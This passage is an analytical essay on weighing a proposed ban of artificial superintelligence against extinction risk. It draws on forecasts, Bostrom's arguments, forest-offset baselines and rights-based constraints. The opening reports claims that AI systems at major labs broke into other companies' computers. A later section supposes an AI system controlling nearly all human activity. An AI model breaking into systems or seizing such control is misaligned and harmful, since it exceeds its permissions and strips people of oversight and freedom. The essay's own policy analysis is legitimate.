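The sponsors expect the bill to prevent a loss of human control. The announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites recent cases in which AI systems at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other companies' computers. It also says that people have used AI to create new viruses, and that AI could help develop bioweapons that kill tens of millions. Neither the announcement nor the summary gives a probability for these disasters, so an assessor has to find one elsewhere. Most of humanity would survive a bioweapon that killed tens of millions, so preventing one would receive much less credit than preventing extinction.

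Critics object mainly to the ban's scope. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that a pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, and wants an AI agency, but thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI for what tomorrow’s AI might do* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. If so, the bill would ban tools people use now as well as ones nobody has built.

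Suppose a narrow reading of the bill removes 2% of future options and a broad reading removes 15%. The narrow ban passes on both the median (5%) and the mean (16.2%) of the AI researchers' forecasts, while the broad ban fails on the median and barely passes on the mean. If other countries kept building, so that an American ban only halved the danger, the thresholds would fall to 2.5% and 8.1%. The broad ban would then fail on the mean too, while the narrow ban would still pass on both. Disagreement about the definition can therefore matter as much as disagreement about the danger, and legislators can settle the definition by drafting the bill more carefully.

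### The case against delay

All these figures treat people's options as constant until a disaster ends them. Many supporters of advanced AI think it would greatly increase those options. If they are right, banning it also gives up the increase. If superintelligence would double people's options when it went well, launching it would give more expected options than a permanent ban as long as the risk of extinction was below 50%. If it added only a tenth, the threshold would be about 9%.

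*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes a similar argument using years of life. Bostrom's 2013 paper supported prioritizing humanity's long-term survival, but here he considers only the interests of people now alive. He compares superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die, since about 170,000 people already die every day from disease, ageing and other causes.

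His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence might cure ageing and keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, life expectancy rises as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the expected benefit. If people could expect 60 years instead of 1,400, the threshold would be about 33%.

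Waiting may still be worthwhile if it makes the launch safer. In another model, the initial risk p falls at a continuous rate r as safety research advances. People's yearly risk of death is m₀ before a successful launch and m₁ after it. The best delay, in years, is

(1/r) × ln(p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁))

or no delay if this is negative. With Bostrom's life expectancies, m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, people should launch immediately at an initial risk of 10%, wait about eight months at 20%, and wait about nine years at 50%.

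Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have a system ready to launch, because they can then study the system itself. He therefore favours developing the technology quickly and perhaps pausing briefly before full deployment. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would impose a pause earlier, when by his argument each year of waiting would advance safety research less.

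A pause could also make things worse. The dangers Bostrom lists include development moving to less scrupulous groups or secret military programmes, and enforcement pushing the world towards totalitarianism. Computing power might also accumulate during the pause, causing AI to advance explosively afterwards. An assessor should subtract these risks from the credit, since each would make the closure less safe than it looks.

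The 97% figure depends on ignoring future generations. Bostrom leaves them for later work, but notes that his earlier paper, from 2003, showed that very long delays could be worthwhile if future people's interests counted. In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, an online discussion of the paper, one reader was confused that a view limited to existing people was so central. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

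Including future people in an option account strengthens the case for waiting but doesn't settle it. Suppose superintelligence would double people's options from 1,000 a year to 2,000, and launching it now has a 10% chance of causing extinction. With a discount factor of 0.99, a ten-year pause is worthwhile if it brings the risk below about 5.8%. With a discount factor of 0.999, it only has to bring the risk below 9.6%, because the options lost by waiting are few compared with those in such a long future. Bostrom's argument is a strong objection to a permanent ban if the benefits are anywhere near as large as he expects, but a weaker objection to a pause that reduces the risk.

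The expected benefits are also a forecast, and nobody can check them while the technology remains closed off. A government that wants to ban advanced AI has a reason to predict extinction, and a company that wants to sell it has just as much reason to promise a cure for ageing.

### Why success leaves no evidence

Suppose the ban in the two-forecaster example goes ahead, and ten years pass without a disaster. Both forecasters expected this, because both believed the ban would work. The outcome therefore gives no reason to trust one of them more than the other, and the credit remains as uncertain as it was when the ban began.

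Leaving the technology open would not have helped much, because a decade without a disaster is only weak evidence against the high forecast. An assessor who began by weighting the forecasts equally should still give the high one 47% after ten years without a disaster, and 27% after a century.

A government that exaggerated the danger can therefore cite the quiet decade as proof that its ban worked, and nobody can use that decade to show otherwise. If the government was right, critics can still say that nothing would have happened anyway. The ban's downsides are also partly hidden, since nobody sees the uses people would have found for the technology.

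Independent evidence of how the technology could cause harm, such as laboratory tests, helps with this problem as it does with circular forecasts. The other way to learn what a closure prevented is to compare it with similar cases that had no closure. Such cases exist for forests but not for humanity as a whole.

### Markets that pay for averted losses

Some carbon markets pay for avoided deforestation. A project developer protects an area of forest and estimates how much of it people would otherwise have cleared. The difference between this baseline and the actual clearing determines how many credits the developer can sell, each representing one tonne of carbon dioxide. Under the older rules, developers usually built the baseline themselves from past clearing in a reference area they had helped choose, and a higher forecast gave them more credits to sell.

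Thales West and colleagues tested these baselines in a 2023 paper, *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation*. They studied 26 projects in six countries. For each project, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted combination of unprotected areas chosen to match the project's deforestation history before protection began. They used later deforestation in those areas to estimate how much forest the project would have lost without protection.

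Most of the projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and the rest had reduced it by much less than claimed. West and colleagues could also compare credits with results for 18 projects, whose developers had expected to produce up to 89 million credits by 2020. Only about 5.4 million of those credits, or 6%, matched a real reduction.

Edward Mitchard and colleagues disputed this later the same year in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*. They argued that West's team had used unsuitable data on forest loss and poorly matched comparison areas, and had made calculation errors that biased the results against the projects. In an earlier study, Alejandro Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues had used a different matching method and found 47% less deforestation in 40 projects during their first five years than in similar unprotected forest. The projects may well have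 protected more forest than West and colleagues found. But a project can reduce deforestation and still sell far too many credits if its developer's forecast was several times too high.

The disagreement also shows how hard the forecast is to check. Researchers disagreed about the result even though they had satellite records, dozens of projects and plenty of unprotected forest. Someone assessing a ban on a technology that could kill everyone has none of these.

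Biodiversity offsets raise a similar difficulty, because a company that destroys habitat in one place can compensate by getting credit for the loss it is supposed to avert by protecting habitat elsewhere. In *Locking in loss*, a 2015 study of offset policies across Australia, Martine Maron and colleagues compared the rates of decline that the policies assumed with recent losses of woody vegetation. Some policies implied that unprotected habitat would decline by as much as 4.2% a year. On average, the assumed rate of decline was more than five times the recent rate of loss. Officials had built these rates into the rules, so forecasts of loss can be too high even when no individual seller chooses them.

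Suppose a company clears 100 hectares and offsets the loss over 20 years. If people would otherwise clear 4.2% of the remaining habitat each year, protecting about 174 hectares saves 100. If the true rate is 0.8%, protecting them saves only about 26, and the company would need to protect about 674 to offset the loss. Accounts based on the 4.2% forecast would show no net loss in either case, but at the 0.8% rate there is a net loss of about 74 hectares.

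Maron and colleagues also point out that an accurate forecast of decline would not stop it. If a company destroys 100 hectares of habitat and saves 100 that would otherwise have been lost, the region ends up with as little habitat as it would have had anyway. Similarly, a closure that breaks even against a forecast of lost options leaves people with about as few expected options as were forecast.

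West and colleagues' estimate was about a sixteenth of what the developers had expected. This evidence from forests does not show that governments exaggerate the danger of extinction by the same amount, since governments do not sell credits by the tonne and officials may have reasons to play a danger down. But if the high forecaster's hazard of 1% were sixteen times too high, the break-even share would be about 6% instead of 50%.

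### What could be done about it

Under the most cautious rule, the assessor gives credit only where credible forecasts agree. The two forecasters agree that the hazard is at least 0.00001, so the assessor allows a closure to remove no more than 0.1% of all options. This rule would have prevented much of the overselling of carbon credits. But under it the assessor rejects the ban on 100 options, and if the high forecaster is right, people lose about 39,700 option-years as a result. If the assessor wrongly adopts the ban, they lose only about 9,900. A single sceptic can also prevent a closure under this rule. Excluding the most extreme answers might not solve this, because the middle 90% of the AI researchers' answers still starts at 0%.

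Agreement between forecasts can also mislead an assessor. Kauk put the AI researchers' question to 241 language models, and the middle 90% of their answers ran only from 3.5% to 15.8%. However, 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk concludes that the models were probably repeating an average of what people had written. Forecasts should count as agreeing only if they were reached separately, which is hard to establish for people who read the same reports.

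Giving a range instead of one figure avoids false precision. The assessor would report that the ban on 100 options could lose 9,900 option-years or gain 39,700, and that it breaks even when the high forecast deserves a weight of about 20%. A legislator can then see what the decision depends on. But a range leaves the decision open, so a government could quote whichever end suited it, and a company could pay for one extreme forecast to make every closure look doubtful.

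A range is more helpful for finding measures that pass on both the low and high forecasts. Winter and Bullock argue that some policies would make AI considerably safer with little harm to innovation. A measure that ended the danger and closed fewer than 0.1% of options would pass on both forecasts. Few measures that close so few options would end the danger, though, and one that removed only a tenth of it would have to close fewer than 0.01% to pass on the low forecast.

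Carbon markets have taken forecasting away from the people who profit from it. In November 2023 Verra, the largest certifier of carbon credits, published new rules for the baselines of forest projects, which are forecasts of how much forest would be cleared without the project. Developers must now use baselines derived from region-wide data and maps of where clearing is most likely, which Verra obtains from other organisations. A government that proposes a ban could likewise leave the hazard estimate to forecasters who have nothing to gain from it.

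Independence costs money and may exclude the people who know most, because they often work for the companies involved or have spent their careers warning about the danger. Someone must also still choose the forecasters. In the 2022 tournament, relying on superforecasters gave a break-even share of about 0.5%, while relying on AI experts gave about 4%. The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower risks of extinction (medians of 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts). But Hadshar warns that superforecasters may have done well at this partly because they are a small group who often talk to one another.

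Another remedy is to record forecasts before the closure begins, including some that events will test within a few years. Forecasters could predict how soon a technology will become cheap enough for small groups, or how many accidents its users will have. Recording these forecasts makes them harder to revise afterwards and gives people a reason to be careful. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), for example, experts predicted the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. One model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed in May, an early and clear sign that the experts may have expected too little progress.

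However, a good record on short-range forecasts may be weak evidence that someone is right about extinction. Karger and colleagues found that the people most concerned about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, so events that test only the short-range forecasts would not show which side was right about the long-range ones. Building a record also takes time, and the danger may arrive first.

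Review dates limit the damage from a bad forecast only if forecasts have improved by then, and opinions can change slowly. The institute asked the same experts and superforecasters about AI's impact by 2040 twice, nine months apart. On a ten-point scale, 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, although AI had advanced rapidly in the meantime. Yearly reviews might therefore repeat the same argument with the same people and give companies and governments another chance to lobby each time, but waiting ten years for a review would leave a mistaken ban in force for longer.

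According to its sponsors' summary, the pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has no end date and would last until the new agency had established its rules and a process for reviewing AI models. If the agency never finished, the pause would become a permanent ban, although nobody had produced a forecast to justify one. A fixed end date would prevent that, but it could let development resume before the rules were ready.

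## When the account approves closing almost everything

Suppose a government, or an AI system as powerful as one, ends the risk of human extinction by controlling nearly everything people do. It decides where they live, what work they do and whom they spend time with, and it stops all research. Everyone is safe and has enough to eat, but people have permanently lost 90% of the things they could once choose to do. Many people would call this a catastrophe, and we test for lost options largely to detect outcomes like this.

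A net option account can still show a gain. With a discount factor of 0.999 and a hazard of 1% a year, the break-even share is about 91%. For each option people start with, they can expect about 91 discounted option-years if nobody acts and 100 if the closure goes ahead. Yet for the first 229 years, the closure leaves people with fewer options each year than they could have expected without it.

A hazard of 1% a year is high, since it gives humanity only about a 37% chance of surviving a century. But with a discount factor of 0.9999, a hazard of 0.1% a year is enough for the account to approve closing almost everything.

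### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) makes the best-known argument that safety might require control on this scale. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm or have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

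Bostrom illustrates what a black ball might be like by imagining that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Most people would never do it, but a few would, out of hatred, for ransom or to see what would happen, and a few hundred would be enough to ruin civilisation. Secrecy would fail because other physicists would rediscover the method, and nobody could confiscate all the world's glass and metal.

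The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. At present, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

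He considers four responses. Stopping all technological development is unrealistic, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Changing people's motives would help little against weapons that anyone can make. Halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation might reduce that risk by only 5% or 10%, because one remaining person could still do it.

That leaves much stronger policing and global governance. In Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a neck tag that continuously uploads video and sound. Software looks for suspicious behaviour and alerts officers, who can send the police. If this cost $140 per person per year, the total would be less than 1% of the world's income. A global authority would deal with states that refused to watch their citizens or that had reasons to use the dangerous technology themselves.

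Bostrom says the hypothesis provides a reason to build such a system, roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable, but he leaves open whether the world should build it. Despots could use the surveillance to prevent rebellion, and a world government that adopted a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. But waiting until a black ball appears could be too late, because the system would take years to build. Building it early and keeping it on standby would create what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

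The surveillance might close few options at first. Bostrom's argument supports only the ability to stop acts that nearly everyone opposes, although he adds that people who know they are being recorded may become more cautious and conventional. The larger danger is that whoever runs the system could later use it to close almost any other option, which an assessor would miss by counting only the acts it forbids on the first day.

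Bostrom's definition of devastation also includes disasters much smaller than extinction, such as the death of 15% of the world's people. If such a disaster could happen only once and would permanently destroy 15% of all options, the break-even share in the example would fall from 91% to about 14%. Under the account, the 90% closure is therefore worthwhile only if there is a danger of extinction or of many smaller disasters.

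### Dangers that the response creates

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, stress that measures against a risk carry their own risks, known as response risks. In the example, the closure's whole gain would disappear if it had a 0.01% chance each year of causing extinction, or a tyranny under which people's remaining options counted for nothing, and few governments could show that their system's risk was lower than that.

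One such risk is that surveillance could create more of the people it is meant to catch. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule drives some of its victims to hate humanity. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. More surveillance could then lead to more would-be destroyers, and so to calls for more surveillance. This hypothesis is plausible but has little direct evidence, since Ćirković relies on the novel and on studies of totalitarianism and does not estimate the size of the effect. Even a small effect would matter, though, because the margin is only 0.01% a year.

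In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) object to treating humanity as a single thing to protect. They warn that a global security elite could pursue its own interests in humanity's name, as powerful states have done before. A single total for everyone's options makes this easier because it does not show who loses freedom and who is in control.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, contrasts the hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even without the new controls. Nobody can test either in the usual way, since both concern all the technologies people might ever invent. Nielsen thinks people's opinions depend heavily on intuitions from their own fields. Physicists and chemists, for example, have often seen simple rules produce violent surprises.

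Nielsen takes the danger seriously but doubts that Bostrom's solution would be worth the harm it would do. He asks whether people could design surveillance that detects catastrophic threats while leaving everyone at least as free as they are today. He sees room for improvement because existing systems have had little outside oversight and have mostly served the organisations that run them. If such a design were possible, nobody would have to choose between extinction and the 90% closure. But he only sketches the idea, and until somebody develops it, an assessor can't assume it will work.

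### Comparison with narrower closures

The 90% closure passes partly because the only alternative considered so far is doing nothing. Suppose a narrow ban would close 5% of options and cut the hazard from 1% to 0.05% a year.

| Policy | Options closed | Yearly hazard | Discounted option-years per initial option |
|---|---|---|---|
| No closure | None | 1% | 91 |
| 90% closure | 90% | 0% | 100 |
| Narrow ban | 5% | 0.05% | 634 |

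The narrow ban is more than six times as good as the 90% closure. The ban would still be better if it reduced the hazard only to 0.85%, or if it had just a 3% chance of working and otherwise did nothing. With these figures, an assessor could recommend the 90% closure only if they were almost certain that nothing narrower would help.

Bostrom suggests narrower measures against biological weapons. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need their own machine. Some laboratories could check the backgrounds of their staff and track dangerous materials. Cremer and Kemp think researchers have dismissed outright bans too quickly because they assume people will inevitably develop powerful technologies. In the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 convention then prohibited hostile changes to the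 environment and seems to have discouraged further research on weather as a weapon.

This limit weakens as the assessor looks further ahead. With a discount factor of 0.99999, the total is about 10,000 for the 90% closure and about 1,860 for the narrow ban. Over such a long period, even a hazard of 0.05% a year almost always ends in disaster, so removing it becomes worth closing almost all other options. The 90% closure has the higher total once the discount factor exceeds about 0.99994.

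Choosing the policy with the highest total adds no new value judgement. But an assessor who prefers the narrow ban even when its total is lower is also judging that people may accept some continuing risk of extinction in order to live freely, and must decide how much risk is acceptable.

Sometimes no narrow ban is available. The ingredients of a weapon may be everywhere, as in Bostrom's example of the easy nuclear bomb, or the danger may come from a technology nobody has foreseen. Bostrom warns that targeted measures protect against only some possible dangers, and perhaps only for a time. Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies in advance so that people can find the dangerous ones and avoid them. A good map would make more narrow bans possible, but Ćirković acknowledges that critics may think the mapping too complex.

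If the only choices are the 90% closure and doing nothing, comparing totals favours the closure, but it need not be permanent. Suppose people close 90% of options for ten years while they look for a narrow ban, and make the closure permanent only if they don't find one. With a 10% chance of finding one, the total rises from 100 to about 153. This assumes that whoever holds power during those ten years will give it up afterwards, which is least likely when they control almost everything.

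### Protection for each person

A total can also hide who bears the loss. Heitzig and Potham's measure of individual power, which reflects how many goals a person can attain, is only the first step in their objective for an AI system. They combine people's scores with the formula

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where I is one person's power in bits, the sum runs over everyone, and ξ is the setting, mentioned earlier, that protects people with little power. When ξ is 1, someone who can be sure of attaining any one of x goals adds 1/x to the sum. A smaller sum gives a higher score.

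This explains the earlier result that, when ξ is 1, no gain to one other person can make up for the loss of someone's last choice. If a person with two goals is left with one, the sum rises by a half. If somebody else goes from two goals to a billion, the sum falls by slightly less than a half. The general limit of 2^ξ − 1 other people follows in the same way. The loss adds 1 − 2^(−ξ) to the sum, and each of the other people starts with two goals, so each one's gain can lower the sum by at most 2^(−ξ).

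The protection is much weaker for people who have plenty of choice. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham calculate that when someone with many options loses one, two extra options for an equally powerful person can make up for it. If the person gaining options has twice as many to begin with, it takes five. They connect the stronger protection for a last choice with the idea that everyone has minimal rights. In the later version, they acknowledge that such strong aversion to inequality might seem extreme.

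But their result concerns gains to other people, whereas preventing extinction averts losses. Suppose three people have two goals each, and two of them will lose their last choice unless the AI system takes the third person's choice away. If the system does nothing, the sum is 1/2 + 1 + 1, or 2.5. If it acts, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/2, or 2, and a lower sum means a higher score. The formula therefore allows the system to take away one person's last choice to save two others'.

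It also gives little protection against a closure that affects everyone equally. Suppose each person starts with 1,000 goals, and someone who has died stays in the sum with one goal, because Heitzig and Potham assume that every situation fulfils at least one. If ξ and their settings for inequality over time and for uncertainty all equal 1, the expected discounted sum for each person is as follows, where lower is better.

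| Policy | Expected discounted sum per person |
|---|---|
| No closure | 909 |
| Narrow ban | 334 |
| 90% closure | 10 |

The 90% closure now scores better than even the narrow ban. A living person with 100 goals adds only 0.01 to the sum each year, while a dead person adds 1, so avoiding a death affects the score far more than keeping the other 900 goals. A closure that left everyone with three goals would score about as well as the narrow ban, so a measure designed to protect people with little power can make extreme control easier to justify.

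The result changes if the sum includes only the living, because each death then raises the score. Suppose two people have eight goals each and a third has two. The sum is 0.75 and the score is about 0.4 bits. If the third person dies and drops out, the sum falls to 0.25 and the score rises to 2 bits. If everybody dies, the sum is zero and the score is infinite. Births lower the score, because each new person adds to the sum, however free they are.

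Heitzig and Potham say that applying their approach to very large populations is likely to raise questions of population ethics and of who counts as human. They leave these questions unresolved, and they do not propose dropping the dead from the sum. An assessor who uses the formula to judge a danger of extinction has to settle these questions first.

A floor is a simpler protection. If everyone must keep at least 200 of their 1,000 goals, the 90% closure fails, because it leaves them only 100. Both approaches add a judgement about fairness, either about how much more a loss matters to someone who has little choice (the formula) or about how much choice everyone should have (the floor). If the floor must hold even when the alternative is extinction, it becomes a constraint that applies regardless of the total.

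### Constraints that no total can override

Nozick defended constraints of this kind in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He considered a theory under which people should minimise total rights violations, weighted by seriousness. Suppose a crime has enraged a mob, which will kill and burn unless the authorities punish someone. Under this theory, the authorities should punish a person they know to be innocent if doing so prevents worse violations. Nozick objected that rights are "side constraints", or limits on what anyone may do to a person, and that nobody may violate one person's rights to reduce the total.

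In a similar case, Bostrom expects that the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter if easily made nuclear bombs had already destroyed a few great cities. If each plotter would otherwise kill a million people, the policy clearly gives a higher option total, but a side constraint against jailing innocent people forbids it.

The usual reply is that such constraints seem irrational. If violating someone's rights is so bad, it is odd to forbid one violation that would prevent five others like it. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler pressed this objection in the 1980s, and philosophers call it the paradox of deontology. Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results.

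One answer is that each person is responsible for their own actions, not for minimising the wrongs that everyone commits. Thomas Nagel added that someone who harms another person as a means has to aim at the harm, and would have to try harder if the harm seemed unlikely to happen. These points do not fully remove the paradox, because it is still unclear why someone may not violate one person's rights now to stop themselves from violating five people's later.

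Frances Kamm instead appeals to people's status. If morality allowed anyone to kill one person to prevent five killings, then everyone would be someone others may sometimes kill for a good cause. A constraint against such killing gives everyone, including the five, a higher status, which they keep even if murderers ignore it. Shelly Kagan replied that people also have a status as beings worth saving, which the constraint lowers by forbidding the act that would save them. Kamm's answer explains what the constraint protects, but people can still disagree about whether that status matters more than the five lives.

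Many philosophers accept a compromise in which a constraint gives way once enough is at stake. Nozick left open whether people may violate rights to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". Larry Alexander objects that any threshold looks arbitrary, since one more person in danger could turn a forbidden act into a permitted one. A threshold is also a problem for an option account because extinction is the most obvious case for an exception, so the constraint may give way exactly when someone proposes the 90% closure.

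That closure also differs from Nozick's example because it restricts the same people it saves. If they freely agreed to give up their options, the closure would not violate their rights. But billions of people would have to agree, and so would later generations, who cannot be asked. Without their consent, someone would be deciding for them that safety is worth losing nine tenths of their freedom.

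Nozick's constraints allow a society to prohibit very risky activities, even by people who might never cause harm, if it compensates those whom the ban puts at a disadvantage. His example was a law that forbids a person with epilepsy to drive. A ban on equipment for engineering pathogens could pass this test if the government compensated the researchers. The 90% closure would almost certainly fail it, because most of what it forbids endangers nobody.

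Such a constraint therefore separates the narrow ban from the 90% closure better than either a total or a formula for combining people's power. It adds the value judgement that some ways of treating people are wrong whatever they prevent. In the example, if only the 90% closure would work and the constraint has no exceptions, people have to accept a 63% chance of dying out within a century.
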